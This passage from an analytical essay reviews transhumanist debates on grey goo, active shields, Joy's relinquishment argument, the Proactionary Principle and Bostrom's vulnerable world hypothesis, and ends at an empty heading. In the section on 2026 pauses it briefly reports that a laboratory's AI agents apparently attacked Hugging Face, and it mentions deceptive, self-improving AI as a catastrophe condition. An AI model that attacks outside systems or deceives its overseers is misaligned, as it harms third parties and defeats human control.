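where A is the Earth's surface area, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and S is the heat arriving from the sun. Freitas assumed that making each kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, which gives an E of about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the replicators warm the planet by only 4°C, it can shed about 10¹⁶ extra watts, and t is then 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. Freitas gives 20 months for the whole process, but the formula covers only the final doubling. By his own rule the heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long, so the total should be more than three years.

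But he chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would notice that much warming at once. Replicators released by accident would not be designed to avoid detection. If they heated the Earth to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. Waste heat would therefore give people a warning, but it would save them only if they had a defence ready.

Self-replicating machines could become dangerous with little warning. In one of Freitas's scenarios, "grey dust" builds itself from the air using sunlight. He calculates that, ignoring the time it takes to spread, the dust would reach 1% of the density needed to block the sun after 1.85 days, and full density about three and a half hours later. Growth would then slow for lack of light. He proposes clearing the air with fleets of non-replicating robots carrying fine nets, launched from a million sites in loads of 88 kilograms.

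That May, Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians' email list, thanked Freitas in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) for putting hard numbers into a debate full of generalities, though he had several concerns. Two days later he questioned whether anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, as grey dust requires, because most larger designs also used other elements. Freitas himself thought this would be very difficult. He also considered an all-consuming replicator "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", since its makers would have to deliberately solve many difficult design problems. His analysis makes the laboratory accident seem much less plausible than it did in 1986, but does much less to rule out an attack.

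### Active shields and the need for a lead

Drexler's main answer to hostile replicators was the "active shield", a standing defence of molecular machines that would find and destroy them, much as an immune system fights infection. He wanted the shield in place before anyone built the weapons. Sixteen years later, Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development".

The shield poses a problem that vaccines do not, because it consists of molecular machines. Its builders need assemblers, and anyone with assemblers can also start building the weapons. The shield can be built first only in the interval between the first assembler and the spread of assemblers to other groups. Drexler therefore wanted responsible, democratic countries to stay in the lead. Freitas and Merkle opposed blocking the research for a related reason. They expected a block to fail and to slow down the defences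 first.

In an essay archived by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired for years, Mark Gubrud rejected Drexler's reliance on a technological lead. Gubrud thought a policy of unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another world war. He preferred arms control, inspections and eventually an integrated international security system, but admitted that this would take unprecedented cooperation and might collapse if countries kept threatening each other. Both plans depend on governments behaving unusually well. Drexler's requires the leader to be trustworthy and its rivals to believe that it is, while Gubrud's requires rivals to accept inspection of a technology that can fit in a small laboratory.

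Writers also disagree about whether a shield would work. Bostrom thought attackers would have the easier task. Freitas was more hopeful, provided that both sides had equally good technology. Defenders could stockpile machines in advance, and those machines would not need to copy themselves or hide. Wrecking a complicated machine is also usually easier than building one. But once the attackers stopped multiplying and began to destroy, only the stockpile would remain fully effective, so Freitas put great weight on finding them early.

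In his example of early detection, defenders would need around 10²¹ microscopic monitors to inspect every cell on Earth apart from bacteria about once a year. The monitors would occupy about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1% of the power humanity was generating. These requirements are small for a planetary defence, but the monitors would enter the cells of every person, animal and plant, and a programming error or a hostile operator could make them cause the disaster they were meant to prevent. In Nanotechnology Now (2004), the novelist who wrote *Nano* called active shields "seemingly suicidal", though he admitted that his own alternative was, in its way, insane.

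### Rules for designers

Drexler and eleven others developed a more modest proposal at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The Foresight Institute published the resulting guidelines. The June 2000 draft included a rule that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

Freitas and Merkle describe two designs for a replicator that would soon halt if it escaped. In a "broadcast architecture", the replicator does not carry a full set of instructions and must receive them from an outside computer. If the operator stops transmitting, the replicator stops building. In a "vitamin architecture", the replicator needs an ingredient that its makers supply and that it cannot find or make in the wild.

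By October 2004 the Foresight Institute had added a way for companies to score their own compliance with its rules. Self-scoring is weak enforcement, though a careful manufacturer would object to little in them. The rules would not stop someone who wants a replicator to survive in the wild.

### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that no shields or rules were necessary because assemblers were impossible. His 2001 *Scientific American* article on how soon people would see Drexler's robots had the subtitle "The simple answer is never," according to the references in Drexler's *Toward closure*.

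Smalley made two scientific objections, which C&EN, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, summarised as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a space about a nanometre across. To control each of them, an assembler would need several arms, but Smalley argued that the arms would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would tend to stick to the arm, so it could not release them in the right place.

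In an open letter of April 2003, Drexler accused Smalley of misrepresenting his work. He had defined assemblers as devices that guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules. They do not need a finger for every atom, because an assembler's arm brings one molecule to the right place, where it reacts through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

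When the two debated in *C&EN* that December, Smalley moved to a different objection. He accepted that enzymes can do such work but argued that they need water, which would prevent them from making many of the materials Drexler had in mind. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) reprints Drexler's response from the following June, in which he said he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion, but none had been willing to endorse the claim about water. Foresight was not neutral, but Drexler was right to question the claim, since chemists carry out many controlled reactions without water.

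Smalley did not prove that assemblers are impossible, and Drexler had neither a working assembler nor a tested way to make its first parts. The National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* describes living organisms as an existence proof for self-replicating nanomachines. Organisms do prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but they use proteins, work in water and can feed on only some materials. They are therefore much weaker evidence for a hard, dry, programmable machine that can digest anything. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, thinks that little in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, is likely to be very wrong, which is a respectable opinion but not experimental evidence.

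Each man also thought the other was harming the field. According to C&EN, Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The magazine's examples of such talk were Bill Joy's 2000 essay, which used the grey goo scenario, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*. The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley dismissed the dangers because he feared for government funding, though such a motive would have no bearing on whether the chemistry works.

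### Drexler's change of mind about grey goo

On 11 June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented the paper as an admission that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines.

The alternative to free-roaming replicators is a nanofactory. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes one in which many tiny fabricators make small parts and other machinery joins these into larger and larger pieces. The fabricators are fixed in place and depend on the factory for power, materials and instructions, so one that came loose could not consume its surroundings. The factory as a whole should still be able to build a second factory, which would allow production to double repeatedly.

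Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, argued that factories of this sort would also be simpler and more efficient than free-living replicators, so manufacturers would have no reason to build the dangerous kind. He called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and complained that it had diverted attention from strategic competition between countries. He still had serious concerns about advanced nanotechnology.

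This addresses accidental release but not deliberate use. The press release conceded that runaway replicators remain possible under the laws of physics, although nobody could build them with the tools of 2004. A terrorist or an army might want one because it spreads by itself. An army with a nanofactory could also produce enormous numbers of ordinary, non-replicating weapons, which is a problem for arms control even if grey goo never appears.

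The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government seven weeks later. Their working group found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating machines of this size in the foreseeable future. It wanted regulators to concentrate on nanoparticles and nanotubes, which companies were already producing and whose effects on health were uncertain. That was sensible advice for a regulator in 2004, but many transhumanists were worried about what might be possible in 2050, which the report did not settle.

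### What forty years without an assembler prove

As of late 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has built a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory. Open Philanthropy's overview of the field found no consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible and little explicit attention to it in universities. Some researchers fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes, and others move individual atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope. Both lines of work might lead to atomically precise manufacturing, but they are far from Drexler's machine. DNA structures usually form in water, without an arm to assemble them. A microscope tip that placed one atom per second would take about 32 years to build one copy of his billion-atom replicator.

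In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty, clean up the environment and extend life. With three years of the decade left after this one, the forecast looks unlikely to come true.

The delay counts more against the danger if one expected assemblers soon. Suppose that in 1986 someone gave assemblers a 50% chance of being feasible and, if they were feasible, a 50% chance of being built by 2026. Since nobody has built one, the chance that they are feasible falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one third. If the same person had been 90% sure that a feasible assembler would be built by 2026, the chance would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. The absence of assemblers is therefore strong evidence against confident forecasts like Kurzweil's, but weak evidence against the claim that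 assemblers are possible and might take a century.

The fear of a laboratory accident was probably a false alarm. Drexler had assumed that useful manufacturing would involve replicators that could spread out of control, but he later found a better design that did not need them. He and Phoenix discovered this by thinking through the engineering, which took few resources, so the early worry was worthwhile. The risk of a deliberate weapon cannot yet be judged because the question of feasibility is unresolved.

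The call for active shields was premature whatever the answer to that question. The biologists who agreed on rules for gene splicing in 1975 were regulating experiments they could already do, but nobody in 1986 or 2000 could test a shield or even say in detail what it would have to stop. A large programme would have had little to work on except more calculations like Freitas's, which one person could do, whereas vaccine researchers could already have used the money. Bostrom ranked nanotechnological weapons four places above engineered pathogens, but a ranking by likelihood does not show where additional funding would do the most good.

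## Giving up dangerous research: Bill Joy and the transhumanist replies

Drexler wanted responsible countries to develop molecular machines first and use them for defence. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, thought that such research was too dangerous to continue. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped to write an influential version of the Unix operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Ray Kurzweil and Max More wrote replies, and the same disagreement later returned in the debate about artificial intelligence.

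### Joy's argument

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he mainly meant intelligent machines. He thought they shared two properties that earlier weapons lacked. First, their products can replicate, so one engineered virus or microscopic robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Second, they require knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities. Building a nuclear weapon required scarce materials and closely guarded information, but a malicious molecular biologist might need only a laboratory. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

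The danger comes from weapons that copy themselves and that anyone can make, because they would allow a few people to threaten everyone. If a weapon copied itself but required plutonium, only governments could make it. If anyone could make a weapon but it killed only people nearby, it would lead to murders but not extinction.

Engineered viruses fit this description best. Joy expected the breakthrough needed to build assemblers to come within about 20 years, but there is still no public sign of it. Advanced AI fits only partly. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, but training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which inspectors could find much more easily than a biologist's bench.

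Joy considered two ways to survive without giving anything up. People could settle other planets, but most of humanity would stay behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Alternatively, engineers could build defences such as Drexler's active shield. Joy thought these would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the weapons, since a faulty shield might attack the biosphere as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

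To enforce this, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering private companies and computer networks. Scientists and engineers would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

If Joy is right about the danger, relinquishment is harder to carry out, because inspectors have very little to look for when a weapon requires only knowledge and ordinary equipment. He recognised part of the problem, writing that verification becomes harder as forbidden work gets more difficult to distinguish from legitimate work. He quoted John Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction but did not estimate how far relinquishment would reduce it.

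### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and had often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed about how much to give up. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to abandon all modern technology, while a less sweeping policy would abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejected both and proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous designs. His examples were the Foresight Institute's rule against replication in the wild and a requirement to use the broadcast architecture.

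Kurzweil thought nobody could abandon nanotechnology as a field because it results from miniaturisation throughout industry. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), given to a committee of the US Congress, he described it as advancing on hundreds of fronts. He argued that stopping it would mean stopping essentially all technology, which would take a totalitarian government. It would also deprive people with cancer and other diseases of future treatments, and push the work underground, where terrorists would have all the expertise.

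Kurzweil admitted to Congress that fine-grained rules would probably prevent accidents but that a determined opponent could get around them. For example, someone could give a replicator enough memory to store its full instructions, so that it no longer needed an outside computer. He therefore placed more weight on defence and called the contest between attackers and defenders "quite clearly a race". He thought the race was most urgent in biology, where the makers of an antiviral drug have to go through regulators but a terrorist making a new virus does not. He wanted faster approval and much more investment, especially in drugs that work against many viruses, because there would be no time to develop a separate treatment for each one. This is close to the policy that Bostrom called differential technological development. Kurzweil thought it was still too early for specific defences against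 nanotechnology.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenders can win such a race. Programmers had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus software kept the damage below 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computing, by his estimate. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that this strengthened his case, because people release them more readily and society responds less seriously than it would to a lethal threat.

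That reply is subject to the limits of trial and error that Bostrom described. Kurzweil explained that the defence against computer viruses grew out of "incremental responses to each new challenge". Programmers could learn this way because they survived each attack and most computers kept working.

Joy and Kurzweil later agreed on one case. In October 2005 they wrote a joint article in the *New York Times* objecting to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. According to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*, they wanted international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. Joy had asked for limits on certain kinds of knowledge, and a limit on publishing genome sequences like this one was narrow enough for Kurzweil to accept.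 But Kurzweil had told Congress two years earlier that widely available knowledge had kept computer viruses under control, so he now seemed to think biology required a different rule.

### More's objections

Max More was less conciliatory. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and relatively easy to detect, so he saw no chance of stopping research that anyone could hide. If only responsible people complied, they would be disarming unilaterally. More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on protection against them.

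More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief costs little and may bring an infinite reward. Joy, he thought, had similarly understated the cost of his policy and overstated its chance of success. The dispute about success can be put more exactly. Let p be the chance of disaster if research continues, and assume that successful worldwide relinquishment would remove it. If some people cheat, the chance of disaster is r. A policy with a chance s of succeeding leaves a risk of (1 − s)r, which is lower than p only if

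s > 1 − p/r

With p at 30% and r at 40%, relinquishment reduces the risk only if it has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. If cheating leaves the risk at 30%, any chance of success reduces it. If a partial ban slows dangerous work enough for defenders to catch up, r is less than p, and even a ban that fails is safer than none. More therefore has to show both that a worldwide ban would probably fail and that a failed ban would make the danger worse.

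His ethical objection does not depend on these numbers. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that already happens to everyone, one person at a time, and considered delaying the cure unforgivable. He also wrote that mere survival is "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he also valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits. Bostrom, by contrast, puts global security first, a disagreement that evidence about bans could not settle.

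Max More also thought genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, whereas Kurzweil ranked biotechnology as the most immediate threat. Both could therefore oppose Joy and still disagree about which defences to fund.

### Whether bans drive research underground

Other transhumanists have repeated the claim about bans, and the philosopher Mark Walker argues against bans in his case for human enhancement. In *Open the Future*, an essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, the futurist Jamais Cascio wrote that history had shown "time and again" that controls drive powerful technologies underground. He expected the technologies to end up with secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations.

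Joy's best example of successful restraint is the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. The reasoning was that such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them and threaten the United States. An international convention banning biological weapons followed in 1972.

The American renunciation appears to have held, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its own programme, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. This partly supports the claim that bans drive research underground, but the hidden work took place in large state laboratories, as Cascio would have predicted, and did not give terrorists a monopoly on expertise. The Soviet programme also predated the convention, so the ban did not create it.

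The example also supports Kurzweil more than Joy, because the countries that signed gave up a type of weapon without having to abandon a field of knowledge. They kept microbiology, vaccines and research on defence.

Restraint failed with nuclear weapons. American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that governments hand over dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, but governments never adopted it. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Baruch had doomed the plan by insisting on sanctions, and that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both sides had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver.

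The Baruch Plan is some evidence for More's prediction that rivals will not agree to give up something with great military value. It cannot show that bans drive research underground, as he also predicted, because no ban ever took effect. In 1969, American officials believed they would be safer without biological weapons even if others cheated, partly because they already had nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union believed this about the atomic bomb in 1946. These two cases suggest, but cannot establish, that restraint is more likely to last when it benefits a country whatever its rivals do.

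### The Proactionary Principle

More later developed a general rule for decisions about new technology. He writes in the first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* that the rule came out of the Extropy Institute's 2004 Vital Progress Summit, where Kurzweil and Freitas were among the keynote participants. He intended it to replace the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that regulators may act against a possible harm before scientists have established that it will occur.

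In the revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More makes six charges against precaution. He says its supporters assume the worst case, neglect established natural dangers, overlook the harm that regulation can do, and ignore the benefits of technology. They also put the burden of proof on innovators and depart from the common law, which holds people liable in proportion to the foreseeable risk. These charges are strong against the strictest version he quotes, which would forbid any new technology until scientists had proved it harmless. Chlorinated water and X-rays would have failed that test. The charges are much weaker against the 1992 Rio Declaration, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and refers to "cost-effective measures". More acknowledges that the versions differ but rejects them all.

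His own principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Officials should use open, simple and scientific procedures, consider all reasonable alternatives, count the benefits that a restriction would sacrifice, and review their decision later. They should judge natural and technological risks by the same standard. More also tells them which dangers should come first:

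- Known and proven threats take precedence over hypothetical ones.
- Restrictions are justified only when the possible harm is severe and has a significant probability, and they must be in proportion to it.
- Threats to human and other intelligent life come before threats to other species.
- Immediate and more certain threats come before distant and less certain ones, but irreversible effects come before temporary ones.

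These rules conflict when the danger is extinction. Suppose a new organism had a 1% chance of killing everyone thirty years from now, while a pesticide was already killing ten thousand people a year. Under most of the rules, the pesticide comes first, because the threat from the organism is hypothetical, distant and uncertain. But extinction is irreversible, and 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, compared with 300,000 from the pesticide over the same thirty years. More asks officials to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which favours acting against the organism. He does not explain how to weigh these rules against each other, or whether 1% is a "significant" probability.

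The burden of proof also affects who bears the harm from mistakes. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) points out that companies may profit from acting early without bearing the full cost of the contamination they cause, while people who depend on the local water have reason to wait. Extinction raises a similar problem. Developers of a dangerous technology would die along with everyone else, but they would keep much of the profit if nothing went wrong and bear only a tiny part of the loss if something did.

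### The dispute moves to AI

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005) complained that Kurzweil had detailed defences against genetic engineering and nanotechnology but not against AI. If no adequate defence is available, slowing down becomes more attractive.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported more than 1,100 notable signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories also argued that society had already paused other potentially catastrophic technologies (*FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*). The proposal was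 much narrower than Joy's, since laboratories could keep using and studying their existing systems, but they did not agree to it.

Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, replied with a list of failed prophecies, including a geologist's warning that a peak in oil production could lead to war, starvation and possibly human extinction. Such failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom, but they cannot show that every such forecast is wrong.

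More opposed precautionary regulation of AI, arguing that people learn through trial and error. David Wood, who has written a book defending "active transhumanism", objected in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More offered only two choices, stopping AI or hurrying towards its benefits. Wood preferred a slower, better-informed route to those benefits.

Wood also disputed More's arithmetic. More had listed eight conditions that he thought must all hold before AI could cause a catastrophe, including that the system is deceptive, improves itself and has an alien morality. If each condition had, for example, an independent 50% chance, multiplying the probabilities would give only about a 0.4% chance that all eight hold. Wood replied that there are many routes to disaster, so their probabilities should be added. A system hacked by criminals, for instance, could do great damage without any alien morality.

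Wood is right that separate routes add to the total, and ten routes at 0.4% each come to nearly 4%. But the probabilities of the steps within each route still have to be multiplied, so his point does not show that the total is large. More's method does not show that the total is small, because if each of his eight conditions has a 90% chance, the product is about 43%. The conditions are also related, since a system that improves itself is probably harder to control.

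Wood's most useful distinction is between harm and ruin. When a failure would be local, he agrees with More that regulators should let people make some mistakes and learn from them. When it could be global and final, he wants people to investigate the possible failures beforehand. This greatly weakens More's case for trial and error, but regulators would still have to decide in advance which technologies threaten ruin. They may act too late if they require strong evidence, but they could restrict almost anything if an imaginable disaster is enough. More has not changed his general view. At a Humanity+ event in January 2026, he argued that excessive caution does existential damage of its own, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026).

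### The calls and pauses of 2025 and 2026

A public statement of October 2025 came closer to Joy's position than the 2023 letter's proposed six-month pause on large training runs. Its signatories called for an indefinite prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, with effects on the speed of progress that are hard to predict. They wanted developers to be able to control the pace, as the title of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* indicates. This is a weaker demand than an immediate pause.

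Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators may find a reason to slow down, but they do not slow progress by themselves. The other two steps require rivals to agree, as the Baruch Plan did.

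The laboratories have also paused some of their own work. In August, after finding that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra*, it delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped any testing or operation in which they could use tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

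These pauses are the kind of fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil favoured, and companies adopted them without a law requiring it. Max More could accept them too, since he has recommended self-regulation and industry standards as alternatives to global rules. The pauses weaken Kurzweil's claim that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company, although a few weeks' delay costs far less than abandoning a product. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that people survived and could investigate. If the first serious failure were ruinous in Wood's sense, a laboratory that paused only after an incident would be too late to prevent the ruin.

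## Engineered pathogens and the spread of destructive capability

Transhumanists who worry about engineered pathogens fear that small groups that no company or government controls will gain the means to cause a catastrophe. A few executives can pause work on the most capable AI models because only a few companies can train them, but biologists work in thousands of laboratories.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom illustrates this fear by imagining two teams of five semi-skilled people, each working for a year. One team builds a single bulky nuclear bomb, and he thinks most cities might escape even if other teams did the same. The other team makes a disease that can kill billions after one release. If that were possible, he expects some group would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. The disease is worse because it replicates, as Joy had warned.

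### The mousepox result

Bostrom had already used an accident in Australia as a warning. According to *Existential Risks*, researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice instead created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people, but Bostrom was alarmed that the result quickly appeared in the open scientific literature. He found it hard to see how anyone could contain such information, however dangerous it was.

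The case is good evidence that scientists can make a pathogen more dangerous without meaning to, and that existing vaccines may then protect less well. It is weaker evidence against open publication. A virus that kills mice in a laboratory may not spread well among them in the wild, and a deadly pandemic requires a virus that does both. Publication also alerted people who work on vaccines. The researchers found the effect by accident, so others could have found it too, and secrecy might only have delayed the problem.

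### The chance of at least one attack

Suppose N people or groups are capable of an attack, and each has the same small chance p of carrying one out in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and there are a thousand capable actors, the chance is about 0.1% a year. With 100,000 actors it is 9.5%, and with a million it is 63%. The risk grows with the number of capable actors even if none of them becomes more malicious. Bostrom reasons similarly when he writes that mass destruction "almost follows from the law of large numbers" once a sufficiently destructive weapon is easy to make. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great loss to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

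The formula gives the chance of an attempt, and many attempts fail. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its earlier biological attacks killed nobody. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the 63% chance of an attempt in the example becomes a 1% chance of a successful one. Even a successful attack may kill dozens of people rather than billions.

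The formula also assumes that all the actors are alike and act independently. Trained biologists with careers and families may be much less likely to attack than the average person, although the FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Actors also influence one another, since one attack may inspire imitators or lead governments to tighten security. If a weapon takes five people to build, they have to find and trust one another, and any of them might go to the police.

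Nobody knows p or N. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that he has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. He is right that people who assert such a trend should give evidence for it. But a record of past attacks would not show a new capability until somebody had used it, so a flat series would be only partly reassuring.

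### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

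Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would work out why. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might search homes for glass and batteries and confiscate them. In Bostrom's more optimistic version, many cities are still destroyed and people live under harsh surveillance. In the less optimistic one, society breaks down until people can no longer build a bomb.

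According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, and states cannot reliably solve their most serious common problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would choose mass destruction. By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology ever threatened extinction.

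Easily made bombs are only one way the world could be vulnerable. A technology might also give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or give millions of ordinary people a reason to cause damage that adds up to a disaster. An experiment might accidentally destroy civilisation. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

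In an online discussion titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one commenter objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, because anyone who keeps drawing will eventually reach a black ball, but accepts that Bostrom does not claim this. Bostrom finds the simple urn inadequate for thinking about research policy, because nobody could choose to draw the safer balls first if every colour came as a complete surprise. He suggests imagining balls with different textures, which give some clue to their colour.

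### Surveillance as a remedy

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would not help much against weapons that anyone can use. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such weapons to destroy civilization, might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

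The estimate follows from uncertainty about how destructive a new weapon would be. It might allow one person to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. This range spans almost four powers of ten, and Bostrom treats each power as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers makes a difference of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in about 8% of cases.

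The remaining options are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In Bostrom's example of such policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. Software flags suspicious behaviour to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks savings on ordinary crime could cover this.

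Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots survive and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He says he is not judging whether these dangers outweigh the benefits, but he argues against waiting, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a blogger might explain how to misuse a published discovery within days. He raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would make a future dictator's task much easier, as Bostrom partly concedes.

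The system would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is planning an attack, and that the monitors catch 99% of them but wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand. They would miss 80 plotters and flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for every plotter. Human officers could clear most of the innocent people, but they could do nothing about the plotters the software had missed. Catching 99% of attackers might save civilisation if each weapon could destroy only one city, but it would not be enough if a single release could kill billions.

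Surveillance of citizens would not restrain governments, and it was a government that ran the Soviet biological weapons programme. Bostrom says stronger domestic control could make conflict between states worse. He therefore wants global governance as well, and notes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide it. This would require even more trust in whoever was in charge.

Bostrom also lists narrower measures against engineered pathogens. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff, and governments could require amateur biologists to hold licences. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own DNA synthesis machines. These measures would not stop every attacker, but they would reduce N while restricting everyone else's freedom much less.

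### AI help for laboratory novices

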